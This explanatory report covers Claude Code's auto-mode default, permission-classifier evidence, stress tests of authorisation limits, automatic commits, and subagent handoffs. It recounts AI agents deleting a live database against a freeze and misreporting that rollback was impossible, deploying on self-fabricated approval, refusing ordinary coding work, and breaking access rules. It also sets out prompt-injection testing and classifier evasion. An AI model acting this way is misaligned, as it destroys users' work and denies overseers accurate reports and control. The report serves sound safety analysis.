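Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described that default as already in force on 28 September. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, gives the same default and lists the exceptions. Scripted runs with `claude -p`, programs built on Anthropic's Agent SDK and organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode. Enterprise customers on versions older than 2.1.283 also keep the manual default until they update. Administrators can turn auto mode off on any version that offers it.

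On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for them. The email most likely concerns apps other than Claude Code, because Claude Code's default had already changed for Enterprise. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it published safety data only for Claude Code. People use the other apps for different work, so the results may not apply to them.

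Changing the default to auto mode helps some users and may harm others. It doesn't affect people who start Claude Code with the bypass flag, because a flag overrides any default. Users who combined manual approval with a broad Python rule gain protection, because auto mode suspends the rule and sends those commands to the classifier. Users who read every prompt are the most likely to be worse off. Those who were content with the old default had no reason to save it as a setting, so Claude Code cannot distinguish them from users who never thought about it. Both groups see a notice once and start in auto mode.

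### The evidence for the change

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. An outside research vendor gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

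The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers refused. Subtraction gives 137 commands that testers refused and the classifier also blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
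| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught all but six of the commands the testers caught, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Neither caught the other 110.

The experiment also gives the clearest evidence of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change with session length. Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved more than four out of five even early in a session.

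Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

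Two outside groups attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that total includes the attacks Apollo had shared, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general.

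Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

### From an average user to every user

The tester experiment gives quite strong evidence that a typical person clicking through prompts is much less reliable than the classifier when faced with a clearly dangerous command. But changing the default also affects people who aren't typical, and the experiment doesn't show how a careful developer would have done. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't distinguish consistently careful testers from lucky ones.

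The setting may have made the testers less careful than usual, because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful, because they knew they were being evaluated. They certainly lacked the knowledge a developer has of a familiar project, such as which database is live and which branches belong to a colleague. This knowledge is much of the reason to ask a human. It matters more for commands that are dangerous only in context than for blatantly destructive ones.

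Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March makes it unlikely that excessive blocking explains the classifier's score, though that rate came from Anthropic employees and an earlier version of the classifier.

The flagged-session comparison is weaker, partly because users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode, which was still optional, may have been more experienced or may have given it different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and six in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including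 all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic has not published the numbers that would rule this out.

The outside tests have no human comparison, so they cannot show whether auto mode is safer than manual approval. The prompt-injection test also reveals little about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks on average even with every check bypassed, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures give a better idea of what review can add. GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of attacks with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for some of that difference. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode.

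Longer sessions raise a further difficulty. The number of dangerous commands that run depends on how many the agent attempts as well as on the share that gets through:

dangerous commands run = commands attempted × share let through

The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier let through 11.0%. For someone like the average tester, auto mode would be worse only if it led the agent to attempt more than about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands. For a user who catches half of them, the threshold is about 4.5 times, and a user who catches 95% would be worse off even if attempts didn't increase. Whether auto mode is safer therefore depends heavily on the user, though these figures apply only to commands as obvious as those in the experiment.

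Anthropic presents longer unattended work as a benefit. It reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. These users chose the mode, so the figure doesn't measure the mode's effect, and pull request counts are at best a rough guide to the number of dangerous attempts. Still, an ordinary user seems unlikely to see an eightfold increase in such attempts, so the change is defensible on average.

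Willison (2026) accepted the argument about fatigue but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation on prompt injection. His example was a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before the tests. The command looks like ordinary project setup, and he could not see how auto mode would stop it. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that security testing has found cases in which Auto-review's permission classifier can be misled.

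In response to the general worry, Anthropic says that users were already avoiding careful review through broad rules and bypass modes, and that auto mode replaces the review they actually did. It has also added protections, including a rule against sending data outside that applies even if the user approves, and a check for uncommitted work before commands that would discard it. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped an agent inside the company from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster). It also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

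### When the request is ambiguous

In an independent stress test in April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 128 requests and found that it let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). This is much less favourable than Anthropic's 17%, but the two figures cover very different kinds of cases.

The researchers wrote requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files and clean up code branches. They varied how precisely each request named its target, how many items it might cover and how sensitive the environment was. Each simulated environment placed permitted targets next to similar ones the agent should leave alone, such as a colleague's job under the same ticket number. An AI judge checked every action that changed something against a fixed list of permitted targets. It agreed with a human annotator on 44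 of 50 sampled actions.

Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions. It never reviewed 51 of the 115, because they were edits to files inside the project folder. For example, when the usual command for deleting a stored file was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded what was stored. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it reviewed. The agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it finished safely with all permissions bypassed.

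Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's. They built the hardest cases they could around the limits of a user's authority, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. The 81% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in a normal week. The unreviewed edits point to a more lasting problem, because Claude Code still allows most edits in the working folder without review. If a running system acts on an edited file, restoring the file through version control does not undo the effects.

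In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the classifier's misses to unstated rules. In November they ran the same 128 tasks on recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and counted only the actions that reached each product's classifier. Of 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request might ask the agent to remove old files under certain tickets, while the answer key allowed it to remove only the user's own files. The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and component, and resubmitted the same actions.

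| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, with stated limits | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, with stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, while stronger models did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. This happened only because the new model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the new model, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

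The agents also behaved better when told the limits. In 384 complete reruns with the added sentence, no agent proposed an unauthorised action. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key and real users would write less complete ones. The Claude Code sample is also small, and the results were unstable. In three rounds of decisions on the same 24 unauthorised actions, the same classifier model missed 13, 10 and 16.

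Much of the 81% therefore reflects missing information, not only poor judgement. The problem still matters to users, who often leave such information unstated. A developer asked to approve the deletion of a colleague's files might recognise the colleague's name, but a classifier can't identify those files as off limits unless someone has specified this. Neither study measured how often human approvers catch such mistakes, so the evidence that auto mode beats manual approval does not cover these cases.

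Auto mode may make ambiguity worse because, according to Anthropic, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which are the obvious way to find out what a vague request covers. Users can state limits in the conversation or in a project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the classifier now also receives. A limit stated only in conversation can disappear when Claude Code compacts a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

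### Changes inside the mode

Much of how auto mode works has changed since March, though its name has stayed the same. The default classifier model is now Sonnet 5, and in many sessions the review runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code used to end a scripted run that reached the limit on blocked actions. Now it still blocks the action but lets the agent continue.

Customers' settings affect whether they receive such changes. Organisations can add to the built-in rules of Anthropic's classifier by including `$defaults` in their list. If they leave it out, their list replaces that set of rules, and they stop receiving updates to it. A developer can also write a personal exception that overrides some of the organisation's block rules. Only a centrally managed deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier, is sure to hold.

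The rules have loosened in places as well as tightened. In March, Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode blocked by default included pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Auto mode now allows pushes to any branch of the current repository, including the main one, unless the branch's name indicates that it is used for publishing or the content breaks another rule. A user who reviewed and approved auto mode in March would have to reread the documentation to learn that the agent can now push to the main branch without asking.

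## Automatic commits and other lasting actions

When an agent pushes code to a project's main branch, it copies the code from the developer's machine to a server that other people rely on. The developer can usually reverse an edit to a local file, but a push may have consequences elsewhere before anyone notices it. An update that lets an agent commit or push on its own can therefore make the agent's mistakes more harmful, even if they are no more frequent.

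### Commits, pushes and checkpoints

Most programmers keep a project's history with a version control program called Git. Saving a file replaces its old contents, while a commit adds a snapshot of the project's files to the history, with an author, a date and a short message, so the developer can go back to it later. Git stores this history in a hidden folder named `.git` inside the project, and committing by itself sends nothing to anyone else.

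A push copies commits to a remote repository, usually the team's shared copy on a server such as GitHub, from which colleagues download the code. Many teams also set up the server to run tests, build the program or deploy it (put the new version into use) when it receives a push. Developers can keep unfinished work on a separate branch, a parallel line of history, until it is ready to join the main branch.

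A checkpoint is a snapshot that a harness takes for its own undo feature. Claude Code keeps its checkpoints outside Git, as does Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Anthropic and Cursor tell users to rely on Git for permanent history.

### What four harnesses save

Aider, an open-source harness for the command line, uses Git the most. According to its *Git integration*, Aider commits every edit automatically and has a model write the commit message from the changes and the conversation. The user can type `/undo` to discard the last change. If a file already contains the user's uncommitted work, Aider commits that first, so a bad edit can't destroy it.

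Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user message and is supposed to commit only on request. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the prompt before and after the release of version 2.0 in September 2025. Both prompts include the rule that the model must never commit unless the user explicitly asks, though in different places. The new prompt adds other rules, including a ban on force-pushing to the main branch and on running destructive Git commands without an explicit request. These rules are instructions to the model and don't block any commands by themselves. They also fail if the agent mistakes its own question for the user's approval to commit.

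Claude Code's rewind command restores files from a checkpoint, but only those that Claude changed with its file-editing tools. It won't bring back a file that Claude deleted with a shell command, even though a bad command is often more dangerous than a bad edit. Anthropic says that rewinding also misses most edits by subagents, and that Claude Code deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the last one by default.

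Codex has the strictest default. Its sandbox lets the agent edit project files but makes `.git` read-only, so commits fail unless the user or Auto-review approves them. Pushes also need approval because network access is off. OpenAI's code change *make .git read-only within a writable root* introduced the restriction, first on macOS, to make unattended runs safer. The `.git` folder holds the project's history and can hold scripts that Git runs automatically, so an agent with write access could damage the history or plant code that runs later. The original change protected `.git` only when it sat directly inside the folder the agent could write to, so opening a parent folder containing several projects left all their histories exposed.

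Because of this restriction, a long Codex session can pile up many edits with no commits between them. OpenAI advises users to commit frequently and to start each task with no uncommitted changes. Codex also recommends read-only access for a folder without version control, which is sensible because Git can restore only what somebody has committed. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review because developers can inspect and undo the edits through version control, but that reason doesn't apply to a file that was never committed.

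According to Cursor's documentation as of July 2025, its checkpoints cover the agent's changes but not the user's. The agent can also run Git commands, and two reports on the company's forum concern faults in how the harness handled them. In *Cursor Able to git commit with out user permission in sandbox mode* (2025), a user of version 2.0.69 complained of unapproved commits. Cursor's staff confirmed that sandbox mode did not apply the user's list of allowed commands to Git commands, and suggested going back to the older terminal tool. The newer tool had apparently introduced the fault. If so, this is a small example of a harness change accidentally weakening a permission check. The experiments on harness versions did not test for this.

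In the other report, *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy wrote that all his uncommitted changes disappeared from view during an agent session. Staff attributed this to a bug in an internal operation that ran destructive Git commands without prompting. They said he could probably recover the work, because `git stash` sets changes aside instead of deleting them, and recommended committing often until they fixed the bug. A permission classifier that reviews the model's requests would probably have missed these commands, since the harness ran them itself.

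### From an edit to a push

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop's payment page. To test its fix, the agent copies a real password for the payment service into a settings file and accidentally leaves it there.

If the harness only edits files, the password exists in one more file on the developer's disk. She can undo the mistake by deleting the line when she reviews the changes or by rewinding to a checkpoint.

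Now suppose an update makes the harness commit after each edit. The password enters the project's history. Deleting the line and committing again removes it from the latest version, but anyone who opens the earlier commit can still read it. The developer has to remove that commit from the branch as well. This takes some knowledge of Git, but she can do it on her own machine, and nobody else has seen the password. If she doesn't notice, though, her next push will include the password.

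A second update makes the harness push after each commit. **Once a commit is pushed, she can no longer undo it from her own machine alone.** If she deletes it from her local history, the server still has a copy. She can force-push to overwrite that copy, but colleagues who have already downloaded the commit will still have it. If the repository is public, a stranger may have copied the password too. The only safe remedy is to cancel the password with the payment company. If the push also triggered a deployment, customers may already be using the new payment page. She can redeploy the old version, but that won't refund anyone the faulty page has overcharged.

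Each of these updates might add only one command to the harness, so a reviewer who judged them by size would treat them alike. But the second removes the developer's chance to catch a mistake while it is still private.

An agent that edits files and runs commands can also affect systems outside the machine without using Git, for example by sending an email or changing a remote database. Ordinary pushes are much easier to repair than force-pushes, which can discard other people's commits. Anthropic's March 2026 rules for auto mode reflected this difference by classing force-pushing over history and mass-deleting cloud storage as irreversible loss, while allowing pushes to the session's own working branch. That exception makes sense for protecting colleagues' code, but it does little to protect a committed password, which leaks just as easily from a working branch.

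A vague request can also cover both local and remote actions. In Anthropic's retelling of the remote branch deletion, the user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the local ones.

### For and against automatic commits

Frequent commits give the user many points to return to, and they survive faults such as the one Razumovskiy reported. Aider also commits the user's work separately, which makes it easier to see who wrote what. Without this separation, when a developer and an agent edit the same file, their changes may be mixed together in a way that neither Git nor a colleague can sort by author.

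The main objection to automatic commits is that they record code before anyone has read it, while developers often treat a commit as a sign that somebody considers the work fit to keep. With Aider, these commits can also include the user's own half-finished edits. Colleagues may find it harder to tell which of fifty small commits a person checked.

Some automatic commits also skip the usual checks. Teams use Git's pre-commit hooks to look for errors or passwords before Git accepts a commit. Aider skips these hooks by default, while the Claude Code 2.0 prompt forbids the model to skip them. Aider's choice probably makes frequent commits faster and less likely to fail, but it removes a safeguard from commits that no human is checking. Users can turn the hooks back on or turn automatic commits off.

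Attribution also causes problems when the label is wrong or unwelcome. Aider began adding a co-author line to commit messages by default in version 0.85.0. Microsoft made a similar change to VS Code on 16 April 2026 by switching a setting that credits its Copilot assistant from "off" to "all". It's FOSS reports that Microsoft merged the change without a release note or any notice to users, and that the new setting credited Copilot on every commit that involved any AI interaction, even an autocompleted line.

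Many users objected. One quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* pointed out that the line wasn't immediately visible and could make a developer appear to be using an AI tool that their employer had not approved. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, said there was no ill intent and some customers expected the feature. Microsoft turned the default off again. But reversing the default or returning to an earlier version of the program doesn't remove the credit from existing commits. Developers would have to rewrite the history, which is disruptive once they have pushed the commits.

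The case for automatic local commits is fairly strong, provided that the harness keeps them on a separate branch and leaves the team's hooks on. The case for automatic pushes is much weaker. A push protects the work if a disk fails and lets colleagues see it sooner, but it doesn't make an agent's mistakes any easier to undo. A harness maker can adopt automatic commits without automatic pushes.

### The Replit database deletion

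Commits and most checkpoints preserve files, but an application's data, such as customer records, usually sits in a database outside Git. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, discovered how much this matters in July 2025 while building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software from users' descriptions.

According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the harness did not enforce it. The application also used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent could reach the real records while working on the program.

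Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands and said it had panicked at empty query results. The claim about panicking is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback (returning the application and its data to an earlier state) would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

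The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. Neon, the company behind Replit's databases, explains that each checkpoint pairs a Git commit with a moment in the database's history, so Replit can load the code from that commit and recreate the database as it was at that moment. Reports that no rollback was possible, such as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, are misleading because rollback worked and the agent had given its user wrong information about it.

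If the feature had covered only code, Lemkin could have restored his whole program and still had an empty database. Git alone would not have restored the database, and neither would the checkpoints in Claude Code or Cursor. A user who sees an "undo" button has little reason to suspect that it might not restore data, and the agent is an unreliable source on what can be restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. Replit began giving each application separate development and live databases, improved its restore feature and gave the agent access to the company's documentation so that it could describe recovery options correctly. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases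 was the most valuable change because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores its instructions.

Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the live database, but the agent can still cause data loss indirectly. When a user publishes an application, Replit updates the live database with any structural changes the agent has made to the development database. If the agent deletes a column in development and the user publishes without noticing, that column and its data are deleted from the live database too.

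The separation has also made recovery more complicated. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that checkpoints capture the complete state of a project, including connected databases. But Replit's *Data recovery* warns that rolling back an application does not restore its live database, and that restoring the database does not restore the code. A user has to restore both to the same point in time, or the old program may look for data that the new database no longer holds. The live database's history goes back only 7 days on the Core plan and 28 on the Pro and Teams plans. Restoring the database also erases newer data, which undoing a code change usually does not. For example, returning a shop's database to Monday removes the orders that customers placed on Tuesday.

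## Subagent output and whose word counts

Jason Lemkin learned that Replit's agent was wrong about rollback because he tried the rollback himself. When an agent reports to another agent, there may be no person able to check the claim. An orchestrator, which assigns parts of a job to subagents, often receives only a paragraph from the subagent that did the work, and it may act on that paragraph within seconds. Whether it should act depends on who wrote the paragraph and what the paragraph proves. The harness supplies much of that information, so an update can change how much an orchestrator relies on a subagent even if the model stays the same.

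### What goes out and what comes back

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a login page, leave the billing folder alone and deploy the result if the tests pass. Claude may hand part of this job to a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context, without the developer's conversation or the files Claude has read. It works from its own system prompt, a message from Claude and, in most cases, the project's CLAUDE.md file.

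If Claude's message omits the restriction on the billing folder, the subagent won't receive it. The subagent can't ask the developer either, because Claude Code doesn't give ordinary subagents the tool for asking the user questions. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation and its tools.

A subagent can return a summary, a full log or a changed file. Claude Code gives the orchestrator the subagent's final report and keeps the remaining steps in a separate transcript, which saves space in the main conversation. However, a summary such as "tests pass" leaves out which tests ran and on which version of the code. A full log would include those details, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context and might contain text that an attacker planted. The orchestrator can inspect a changed file and test it again, but the file doesn't show what else the subagent did,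 such as sending data to another server.

Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A test result from the lowest layer can therefore pass through three reports before it reaches the main agent, and each report may omit a qualification.

### One sentence under three labels

A model receives the user's request, a subagent's report and a test program's output as text in a single prompt. The harness has to mark where each piece came from, because the model should treat a sentence such as "tests pass, safe to deploy" differently depending on its source.

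| Source of the sentence | What it establishes | What the orchestrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user (an instruction) | The user accepts the risk of deploying | Deploy, within any limits the user has set |
| A subagent (a report) | The subagent reached this conclusion | Check the test results, and look to the user's own words for permission |
| A test script (evidence) | The tests that ran passed on that version of the code | Rely on the test result, but not on "safe to deploy" |

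A user who authorises a deployment can still be wrong about the tests, and an accurate test log doesn't authorise a deployment. The developer in the example gave permission on one condition, so the orchestrator needs the permission from her and the facts from the log. A subagent's report is a poor substitute for either, since coding agents sometimes declare success without running the tests. Even a genuine log can mislead if the subagent edited the tests first.

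Claude Code puts a header on each returned report stating that any instructions or approvals inside it are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report before Claude reads it. If the text imitates the harness's messages or the markers that open a new turn, the scan inserts a backslash so the imitation reads as ordinary text. The scan also adds a warning line to reports that imitate certain harness tags or mention permission settings, such as the one that bypasses all checks.

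Anthropic notes that the scan removes nothing and doesn't judge whether the content is malicious. A plain sentence such as "the user has approved this deployment" matches none of the patterns Anthropic describes, so Claude would have only the header as a warning not to believe it.

### When an agent takes its own words for the user's

Some users report that Claude has confused its own text with theirs. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes one case. Dwyer asked Claude to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the uncorrected draft. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied that Dwyer had written the message. Dwyer had turned off permission checks for his agents, so no prompt interrupted the deployment. Claude then fixed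 the errors and published the article again.

In April, Dwyer described two more cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. A Reddit user said that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and then attributed the instruction to the user. Another person shared a transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

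Dwyer suspected the harness of labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. Readers objected that they had seen similar confusion in other interfaces and with other companies' models, which would suggest that the models were the cause. Some thought it happened mostly in long conversations near the model's context limit. Dwyer added these objections to his article but did not settle whether the harness or the model was at fault.

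An engineer could settle a case by examining the exact request the harness sent. If the stray sentence was labelled as the user's, the harness was at fault. If it was labelled as the model's and the model still attributed it to the user, the model made the mistake. Screenshots of a conversation don't show which happened. Since 14 October 2026, Claude Code's local transcripts have also recorded the system prompt, tools and parameters of each request, which should make such cases easier to reproduce.

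A harness can reduce the harm even if the model causes the confusion. In a July 2026 release, Anthropic changed Claude Code's notifications about background tasks to state that no human input had occurred. According to the release notes, this prevents Claude from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. Anthropic had evidently found a problem of this kind, though nothing in the notes links it to Dwyer's cases. It is also impossible to tell from a few striking accounts how often the problem occurs.

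### Auto mode's two checks on a handoff

In auto mode, the permission classifier also reviews delegation. In March 2026, Anthropic described two checks, one before a subagent starts and one after it finishes.

The classifier checks a delegated task before the subagent starts because the orchestrator's message appears in the subagent's session where a user's message normally would. Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" and Claude tells a subagent to delete every remote branch older than 90 days. A classifier given only the subagent's session would find an explicit request for the deletion. When Claude delegates the task, the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote and block the subagent from starting.

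The final check is for a subagent that received a harmless task but then read a file or web page containing planted instructions. Before the result goes back, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the result but puts a security warning at the top. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now also reviews the subagent's final report. Since version 2.1.222, it has also reviewed messages that Claude sends to other agents, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.

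The objection to a check that only warns is that the orchestrator may ignore the warning. The orchestrator is a model reading text, and the suspicious report comes right after the warning and may be persuasive. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it, but the orchestrator has no such protection from a subagent's report. When Anthropic tried including the explanations, along with tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

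There are reasonable arguments for delivering the result. Withholding it because of a false alarm could waste hours of useful work. If the subagent was compromised, the orchestrator needs to know what the subagent changed so it can repair the damage. The classifier also reviews risky actions the orchestrator takes afterwards, so a bad report doesn't lead directly to a harmful command.

That last protection is weaker when the user's permission depends on a fact. If the developer wrote "deploy if the tests pass", the March classifier would receive her instruction and the deploy command but not the tool results, so it could not determine whether the tests had passed. A false report that they had passed could then lead to a deployment that looked authorised.

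Holding flagged results until a person reviews them would close much of this gap, and would interrupt the user only when the classifier flagged something. Anthropic's March account gives no figures on how often the final check flags a result or how orchestrators respond, so it's hard to judge how often users would be interrupted.

### What an update can change

Between 7 October and 9 November 2026, Anthropic's changelog lists several changes to how subagents run in Claude Code and what people see of them, but no new model.

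On 16 October the desktop app and VS Code began running all subagents started from the main conversation in the background, as the terminal already did. Previously Claude could choose to wait for a result. Background work saves time, but Claude or the developer may edit the same files before the subagent reports back, so a report that tests pass may apply only to an earlier version of the code.

Three days later, VS Code stopped streaming each step of a background subagent into the chat and began showing a single status line. Developers can still open the full transcript, but someone who used to notice an odd command scrolling past would now probably miss it. By contrast, a change on 3 November added a notice to the main view for when auto mode's check returns no answer about a subagent's action. Previously, the main view showed nothing in that case.

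The harness also contains instructions for the orchestrator when something goes wrong. On 6 November Anthropic changed the message that Claude receives after safeguards stop a subagent. Claude should now retry with a narrower request or tell the user, instead of doing the work itself. This seems sensible, since an orchestrator that takes over a blocked task defeats the purpose of blocking it.

A few words from the harness can also determine whether an agent delegates. In the forum report *System Prompt breaking reliable Subagent Spawning*, a Cursor user complained that subagents no longer reliably started others. The user had found a reminder in the subagents' context that read "Do not spawn additional subagents unless requested by the user or parent." Limiting delegation may well be safer, but it broke a workflow the user depended on.

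Permissions are the most important thing a subagent can inherit. A developer can set a permission mode in a subagent's definition file, such as plan mode, which allows research but no edits. Claude Code applies that setting while the main conversation is in manual mode. If the main conversation is in auto mode, Claude Code ignores the setting and runs the subagent in auto mode too. Anthropic gives users of its Agent SDK a similar warning.

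This rule interacts badly with the change of default described earlier. If a team had restricted its code reviewer to plan mode but never chosen a mode for the main conversation, the reviewer would have become able to edit files once sessions began starting in auto mode, even though nobody had changed its definition. **A limit on the subagent's tools is more reliable than a permission mode** because it applies whichever mode the main conversation is in.

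If a background subagent asks for approval and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation. Until Claude Code version 2.1.267, a definition file could apparently put a subagent into bypass mode while the main conversation still required approval. Claude Code now ignores that setting unless the main conversation is also in bypass mode.

The documentation of these rules has sometimes been wrong. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* examined a feature that starts subagents as part of a larger workflow. According to Anthropic's documentation in June 2026, these subagents always ran in a mode that approves file edits but not most commands. PromptArmor found that in version 2.1.168 they inherited the user's mode, including bypass mode. Anthropic was due to turn the feature on by default on 8 June. PromptArmor sells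 monitoring of AI vendors and described no actual attack, but an administrator who approved the feature based on the documentation would have approved something riskier than it described.

### A refusal bug that came back

An instruction that works in the main conversation can fail in a subagent. *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code* (Pico, 2026) describes two GitHub issues about a reminder that Claude Code attached to file read and search results. The reminder was meant to stop Claude from improving malware, but it included the unqualified words "you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code".

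Anthropic closed the first report, issue 47027, as fixed in version 2.1.92. A user running version 2.1.111 later filed issue 49363, reporting that three of five Opus 4.7 subagents assigned to an ordinary open-source project had refused to write code. One of the three produced a detailed plan instead. The issue was still open on 29 April 2026. In *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the bug, another user described similar refusals in Claude Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic product, and complained of paying for every failed session.

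Pico says the main agent read the reminder charitably, while the subagents, which had less context, took it literally. This is plausible, because a subagent doesn't receive Claude Code's main system prompt or the conversation that would show the work to be legitimate. But Pico's employer sells identity tokens for agents, which the article presents as the solution. Some of the article's details are also doubtful. For example, it dates the second issue to three weeks before 29 April, although Opus 4.7 only reached users on 16 April.

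The bug may have recurred because a later release undid the fix, or because the fix never covered every case. The new model may also have followed the same wording more literally than the old one did, in which case the bug could return without any change to the harness. Testing the reminder with each new model, in subagents as well as the main conversation, would catch any of these problems. The tests would also need to include real malware, because softening the reminder could stop the model from refusing requests it should refuse.

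### Measuring what teams of agents do

For *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues built 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task had rules on which tools and records each agent could use and what it could tell the others. The requests were harmless, but the simulated services also held records that looked relevant but were off limits. The researchers logged each tool call, record access and message between agents, so they did not have to rely on the agents' own accounts to decide whether an agent had broken a rule.

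The adherence score is 1 when agents break no rules, and falls with the number and severity of violations. Single agents scored 0.91 for tool use and 0.85 for access to records, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63. In a typical team task, more than half of the agents broke at least one rule.

Part of this gap may come from how the tasks are designed. A task with several roles, each with its own permissions, has more rules to break, and an agent working alone has no colleague whose job it could take over. The scores therefore don't show that agents become more careless in a team, but they do suggest that an update which splits work among subagents creates new boundaries that agents will often cross.

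The harness also made a considerable difference with the same model.

| Model | Harness | Task completion | Rule adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.68 | 0.53 |
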